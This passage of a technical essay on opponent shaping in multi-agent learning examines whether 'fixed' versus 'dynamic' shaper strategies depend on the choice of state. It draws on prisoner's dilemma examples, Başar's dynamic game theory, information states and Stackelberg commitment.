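The frozen agent shows that a co-player can be exploited as a learner even if its weights never change. Its memory holds what it has learned about the other player, so a shaper's augmented state needs to include that memory in place of $\phi$. The network's rule for updating the memory replaces $f$. Teaching and exploitation can then happen within one 100-round episode.

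With mixed training, each agent is both learner and shaper, roles that were separate in the staged experiment. During an episode, each agent uses its memory to adapt to its co-player, which makes it open to extortion. Between episodes, changes to its weights favour behaviour that exploits the same adaptation in others. Partway through training, both kinds of agent tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and then became more cooperative.

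Weis and colleagues say that their method needs no explicit separation of timescales. Their experiments still have a fast process, in memory, and a slow one, in the weights, but both now take place in every agent. The method also needs no assumption about how the co-player learns, although the experimenters still choose the tabular players and how often they appear.

The regress remains at the level of the weights. A2C updates each agent's weights as if the co-player's current policy were fixed, and so does M-FOS in self-play. Each agent learns to influence what its co-player does later in the episode, but its training doesn't account for how its play will change the co-player's weights. A player that planned over many episodes could still try to exploit this.

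PPI draws on a more ambitious answer to the regress. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent that considers possible "universes", each of which specifies how all the agents, including itself, behave and learn. It therefore doesn't model the co-player at one level and itself at another. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions converge to the truth even while everyone is learning. Agents of this kind can predict each other consistently without working through an endless series of levels.

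Such an agent may cooperate for a reason unrelated to shaping. If it believes that its co-player reasons similarly, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the co-player will cooperate too. This could in principle contribute to cooperation between PPI agents, which have the same design and predict their own actions along with the co-player's. But A2C agents don't predict their own actions in this way, and they also learned to cooperate in the mixed population, so this reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary for cooperation.

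The theory also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Under certain assumptions, Weis and colleagues prove that PPI has stable points, where no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the play it helps to produce. If the predictions are also perfect, each agent is playing a best response to its own model, but the model only has to be right about what happens in play. Two agents that always defect can therefore meet this condition even if each wrongly believes that cooperating would bring the worst possible payoff from then on, because neither ever cooperates and tests that belief.

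## Whether the fixed and dynamic labels depend on the choice of state

Teaching a learner and then exploiting it can be described either as changing play or as one fixed rule. If both descriptions fit the same moves, the contrast between fixed commitment and dynamic shaping may only reflect how the state is defined. The opposing view is that two shapers can make the same moves in one trial and still differ in what they would have done if the trial had gone differently.

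### One run described with four states

In one example, the learner's only parameter is $p$, its probability of cooperating in any round of the prisoner's dilemma. It starts at 0.5, and the step size is 0.05. An episode against tit-for-tat then raises $p$ by 0.046, and an episode against constant defection lowers it by 0.05. The shaper plays tit-for-tat in any episode that begins with $p$ below 0.9, and otherwise defects throughout. In a trial of 16 episodes, it plays tit-for-tat for the first nine and then alternates, defecting in episodes 10, 12, 14 and 16.

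The shaper opens episode 9 by cooperating and episode 10 by defecting. A stationary policy must respond to the same state in the same way, so the fixed or dynamic label depends on whether the state is the same at the start of both episodes.

| State | Start of episode 9 | Start of episode 10 | Is the run stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner state | No previous moves | No previous moves | No |
| Inner state and clock | No previous moves, episode 9 | No previous moves, episode 10 | Yes |
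| Inner state and $p$ | No previous moves, 0.868 | No previous moves, 0.914 | Yes |
| Full history | Eight episodes of play | Nine episodes of play | Yes |

If the state includes the clock, the shaper's rule is a list of 16 entries. If it includes $p$ instead, the rule is a threshold at 0.9. If it includes the full history, any play would count as stationary. The moves, the payoffs and the learner's path are the same in every row, so the label seems to depend on what the state records rather than on how the shaper behaves. Even rounding $p$ to one decimal place changes the label, because the shaper then records 0.9 at the start of both episodes and the run is non-stationary again.

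The term "fixed commitment" has a similar weakness, because it means playing one inner policy in every episode and so depends on where episodes begin and end. If the whole trial counted as one long episode, a recurrent shaper with frozen weights would be playing a single policy throughout. There is a natural place for the boundary when the co-player updates between episodes, but no obvious one when it learns after every round, or in its memory as Weis and colleagues' agents do.

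Fixed and changing play also sometimes earn nearly the same amount. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* considers a zero-sum game in which a shaper could play a fixed mixture of actions that guarantees the game's value. Against a family of learners that includes Hedge, the shaper can instead play the actions in any order, as long as it plays each about as often as the mixture would. It then earns at least what the fixed mixture would earn in a continuous-time version of the game, minus at most one point per action in the mixture, which is negligible per round over a long game.

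### Rules that agree only on the path

Dynamic game theory, the subject of Başar and Olsder's *Dynamic noncooperative game theory* (1982), classifies strategies by the information they use. Staňková and De Schutter (2011), in *Stackelberg equilibria for discrete-time dynamic games*, distinguish three kinds of information. With open-loop information, a player knows only the starting state; with closed-loop information, every state so far; and with feedback information, only the current state. Bressan, in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, describes open-loop controls as depending only on time.

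If the state is the learner's $p$, a calendar rule is open-loop, the threshold rule is feedback, and a rule that waits until $p$ has risen for five episodes in a row is closed-loop.

When nothing is random, strategies that use different information can produce the same path. Staňková and De Schutter call these different representations of one policy, which is close to the artefact argument. But representations can differ in how they respond to states that never arise, and that difference can change the outcome if another player takes the whole strategy into account.

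Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, illustrates this with a game he first published in 1974. A number starts at $x_0$. The two players choose $u_0$ and $v_0$ at the same time, giving $x_1 = x_0 + u_0 + v_0$. The first player then chooses $u_1$, giving $x_2 = x_1 + u_1$. Both players want to bring the final number near zero and keep their own choices small. In the simplest version, the first player's loss is $x_2^2 + u_1^2 + u_0^2$ and the second's is $x_2^2 + v_0^2$.

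Once $x_1$ is known, the first player's best last move is $-x_1/2$. But the first player can also adopt the rule

$$u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + c\,\big(x_1^2 - \hat x_1^2\big)$$

where $\hat x_1$ is the value that $x_1$ takes if both players do as expected, and $c$ is any constant from a wide range. The bracket is then zero, so the last move is $-x_1/2$ whatever $c$ is. If the second player does less than expected, however, $x_1$ is too high and the extra term pushes $x_2$ up, which hurts them both. The second player therefore makes more effort at the start.

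| $c$ (with $x_0 = 1$) | First player's loss | Second player's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near 1 |

Each row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and there are uncountably many more. The last move follows the same formula in all of them, but they differ in a response the first player never has to make.

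Başar addresses this by adding a small random shock to the state at each step. Because $x_1$ then almost never equals its predicted value, the extra term would make the first player worse off, and only the rule with $c=0$ remains an equilibrium. Even with shocks, though, the equilibrium strategies still use the whole record of past states in games where each state depends on the previous two.

A naive learner doesn't consider what a shaper would do off the path of play, so in the 16-episode run it responds identically to the threshold rule and to a calendar that lists the same episodes. The two rules produce different moves only if something disturbs the learner.

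### Disturbing the learner

The threshold rule and the calendar respond differently to interventions on the learner, however the state is described. Suppose an experimenter freezes the learner at the start of episode 5, when $p$ is 0.684. Under the threshold rule, the shaper plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the trial, because $p$ never reaches 0.9. Under the calendar, it still defects in episodes 10, 12, 14 and 16. If the experimenter instead lets the learner continue but resets $p$ to 0.5 just before episode 10, the shaper returns to teaching under the threshold rule but defects at once under the calendar.

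The test shows what a shaper's play depends on, not how well it plays. Only seven episodes remain after the reset, too few for the shaper to benefit from a second round of teaching. Over those episodes, the calendar averages −1.25 per round and the threshold rule averages −1.38.

The result can still depend on the choice of inner state. Tit-for-tat also makes different moves when the experimenter replaces the learner, so we can call it unaffected only if we compare inner policies instead of moves, which requires deciding which memories belong to the inner game. Khan and colleagues' shaper whose memory was cleared after every episode is a hard case because, in 100-round episodes, its play responded to what the co-player had learned even though its inner policy never changed.

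The experimenter can largely avoid this difficulty by reporting separately whether the shaper's next move depends on the co-player's last move, on earlier moves in the episode, on earlier episodes, on the date, or on parameters that the co-player's moves haven't yet revealed. To test the last of these, the experimenter can present two co-players that have made identical moves so far but have different parameters. Only a shaper with access to the parameters can treat them differently. The fixed or dynamic label roughly summarizes these separate results.

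### The payoff gap

Another measure is how much a shaper loses by ignoring the learner:

$$G = V^*_{\text{sufficient}} - V^*_{\text{inner}}$$

The first term is the best value attainable with a sufficient state, and the second is the best value attainable by a stationary policy on the inner state alone. The first term is the same for every sufficient state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives conditions under which a compressed state is sufficient, meaning that the best stationary policy on it earns as much as the best policy that uses the complete history.

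The second term does depend on the inner state, and so does the interpretation of the gap. In an example that Sinha and Mahajan discuss, an agent starts in the first cell of an endless row. In each cell, one of its two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves it one cell to the right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the cell's colour, which is one of two and doesn't reliably indicate the right action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best deterministic stationary policy on the colours is worth 4.02, and simulations suggest that randomising doesn't help. An agent that always chooses correctly gets 10.

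The gap is large, but giving the agent a clock closes it completely. The starting cell is known and nothing is random, so the agent can list the correct actions in advance and follow them without looking at the cells. A gap between the inner state and a sufficient state therefore shows that the agent does better by changing its play, but not that it must track anything.

A clock is also enough in matching pennies. When the learner starts at 0.5, playing heads in odd episodes and tails in even ones earns as much as the earlier two-episode cycle, which depended on the learner's parameter. Tracking the learner can earn more if its starting point is uncertain, as when one action in the three-action game had an unexpected head start.

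It is therefore more informative to report the best value for several states, such as the inner state alone and the inner state with a clock, the learner's parameters, or the full history. The differences between these values are properties of the game and the co-player. They can be zero, as in constant-sum games against no-regret learners in the long run, or small, as in the Coin Game, where the inner state already contains traces of the past.

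### What the shaper has to know and remember

Rules also differ in what they require the shaper to remember and observe. Tit-for-tat needs one bit of memory, for the co-player's last move. The 16-episode calendar needs another four bits to count episodes. The threshold rule needs no memory of earlier episodes if the shaper can read $p$ directly. A shaper that can only see moves has to estimate $p$ and store the estimate.

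The total memory required therefore depends on what the shaper can observe. Access to the co-player's parameters can replace memory, and so can a game board that preserves traces of earlier moves. For a given set of observations, however, the pattern of responses determines the smallest memory that can produce it. For example, a shaper that follows a calendar must still count to 16, even if its policy is written as a "stationary policy on time".

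### Taking the smallest sufficient state

One way to make the label less arbitrary is to insist on the smallest state that loses nothing relevant. Sinha and Mahajan call a state $z_t$ an information state if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t, a_t] = r(z_t,a_t), \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the complete history, $a_t$ the player's action and $r_t$ its reward. Given the state and the action, the rest of the history must not improve the prediction of the reward or of the next state. This is weaker than requiring the state to predict everything that follows, so it allows smaller states.

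One way to find such states is to group histories by bisimulation. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines bisimulation so that two histories may share a group only if every action gives the same reward distribution after both, and the same probabilities of moving to each group next. Keeping every history in its own group meets this condition trivially, so the natural candidate for the smallest state is the coarsest grouping that meets it. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) proves that causal states, which group histories that lead to the same predictions, form a coarser bisimulation of the process whose states are complete observation histories.

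For a known learner with the single parameter $p$, the coarsest grouping at the start of an episode combines all histories that lead to the same $p$. If the learner uses momentum, histories with the same $p$ but different momentum must be in separate groups. The look-ahead best-responder in Lu and colleagues' experiment always computes its response to the shaper's next policy from scratch, so all histories can share one group.

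Using the smallest state makes "stationary" more informative, because adding irrelevant variables can no longer make a rule stationary. If the trial has the same chance of ending after every episode, the smallest state doesn't include the clock, so a rule that depends on the date isn't stationary. Permanent tit-for-tat and the threshold rule are both still stationary, but only the threshold rule depends on the part of the state that describes the co-player's learning. This difference gives a usable definition of "fixed" and "dynamic", although someone still has to specify which part of the state belongs to the inner game.

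It also requires several other choices:

- **The class of co-players.** If the shaper faces one of two learners with different step sizes, $p$ is no longer enough, and the state must include a belief about the step size. If it must work for every possible co-player, no compression is possible. For any two different histories, some co-player would cooperate after one and defect after the other, so the smallest state is the complete history. Every policy is then stationary, as in the artefact argument.
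- **The horizon.** A fixed final episode puts the remaining time back into the state, and the calendar becomes stationary again.
- **What the shaper observes and wants.** A shaper that can't read $p$ has to build its state from observed moves. And a state that must predict every observation may be much larger than one that must predict only rewards. Freed and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that must track traffic lights but not the positions of leaves on nearby trees.

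Once these choices are made, the problem determines the coarsest grouping. The objection shows only that the smallest state depends on the task, not that it is arbitrary.

The shaper also has to choose how much prediction error to accept. Sinha and Mahajan allow an error of up to $\varepsilon_t$ in predicting the reward and up to $\delta_t$ in predicting the state's own next value, and describe results showing that the loss in payoff varies continuously with these errors. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss is also bounded when the player optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. A larger tolerance permits a smaller state. With a step size of 0.0001, for example, the 16 episodes would move $p$ by less than 0.002, so a shaper that knew the starting value could treat the learner as frozen and use only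 the inner state.

Freed and colleagues measure how far a state is from being sufficient:

$$\Delta = \sum_t \big[\, I(z_{t+1};\, H_t \mid z_t, a_t) + I(r_t;\, H_t \mid z_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

The function $I$ measures how much the history improves a prediction based on $z_t$ and $a_t$. The program trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and an adversary to predict it from the full history. If the adversary predicts better, the current state is missing relevant information from the history.

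A similar comparison could show whether a recurrent shaper's memory contains everything useful about its co-player. But the method has so far been tried on control tasks, such as simulated robots with distracting backgrounds. It also tests only whether the state contains enough information, so a state that preserves the whole history gets the best possible score, zero. Freed and colleagues therefore limit the state's capacity so that the program tends to discard information it doesn't need.

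### When the co-player knows the rule

M-FOS keeps its weights fixed throughout a trial, so its meta-policy is a commitment at the level above the inner game. The same reasoning applies to any planned sequence. Sinha and Mahajan describe a designer who chooses a decision rule for every time step but observes nothing during play. The designer's best plan comes from a fixed map that takes the probabilities of the possible situations and returns the next decision rule. Earlier work called this map a meta-policy. Since the designer can calculate the probabilities in advance, the whole sequence of changing rules is settled before the first move.

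A Stackelberg leader keeps to a rule and also, as Deng and colleagues put it, commits publicly. A naive learner, however, responds only to play it has experienced.

This difference can reverse the result of the three-action game. Playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 earned 900 points against a learner that followed past scores. If the shaper announces this schedule and the learner believes it, the learner plays Left against Top and Mid against Bottom. The shaper then earns 0 in the first half and loses 1,000 in the second. No announced schedule can earn more than 0, because the learner can play its best reply in every round.

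Suppose the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma announces the threshold rule, and the co-player can set $p$ afresh before each episode. The co-player then does best to stay just below the threshold, where the shaper always reciprocates. At $p = 0.89$, the shaper averages −1.11 per round and the co-player −1.10. Against the naive learner, the same rule gave the shaper −0.60 and the learner −2.15 from episode 10 onwards. Against a co-player with foresight, the shaper would do better by announcing permanent tit-for-tat, which gives both players −1.

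Foresight in the co-player can also help the shaper, because a co-player that understands the rule can respond to promises and threats. In the three-action game, suppose the shaper announces that it will play Bottom for 980 rounds and Top for the last 20, provided the learner plays Right against Bottom. If the learner breaks this condition, the shaper will play Bottom with probability 0.49 for the rest of the game. A learner that complies earns 0 for 980 rounds, then 2 points in total over the last 20 by playing Left against Top. A learner that switches to Mid gains 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards. The learner with foresight therefore complies, and the shaper earns 1,960 points, more than twice what it earned by exploiting the learner that followed scores.

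Başar reports that in a standard class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a leader can achieve its lowest possible cost with a rule that uses only the current state, the previous state and the time. The previous state lets the leader detect whether the follower complied. Staňková and De Schutter explain that under such a rule, the leader makes the intended move if the follower complied and penalizes the follower otherwise.

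But the shaper may not want to keep its promise. By round 981, the learner has already complied, and 20 rounds of Top would earn the shaper nothing. If it could make a new announcement, it would promise nine more rounds of Bottom and 11 of Top, and earn another 18 points. It would also rather offer a new deal than carry out its threat, which would make it lose 0.04 per round. A learner that expects such revisions has no reason to believe the original announcement.

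Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The classic account is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, however, its best choice is to protect them, so people who foresee this build there anyway.

Game theorists therefore distinguish a global Stackelberg solution, in which the leader commits to a whole rule at the start, from a feedback solution, in which it chooses again at each stage. In the three-action game, a leader that chose again in every round, without regard to the past, could earn at most 0 per round, compared with the 1.96 it earns with the announced promise and threat.

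Frozen weights can solve the shaper's commitment problem within a trial because they prevent it from revising its announcement. But the co-player must be able to check that the weights are frozen and what behavior they produce. Whoever trains the shaper can also change the weights before the next trial, so a promise covering many trials needs another guarantee.

A co-player might also learn the meta-policy without any announcement. Khan and colleagues argue that if a shaper can't adapt within a trial, its co-player can learn a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, such a shaper can do no better than choose at random. The same reasoning applies to the meta-policy if the co-player remembers earlier trials. After several trials in which it cooperated and was then exploited, the co-player could learn when to stop cooperating, and the shaper would gain from changing its meta-policy.
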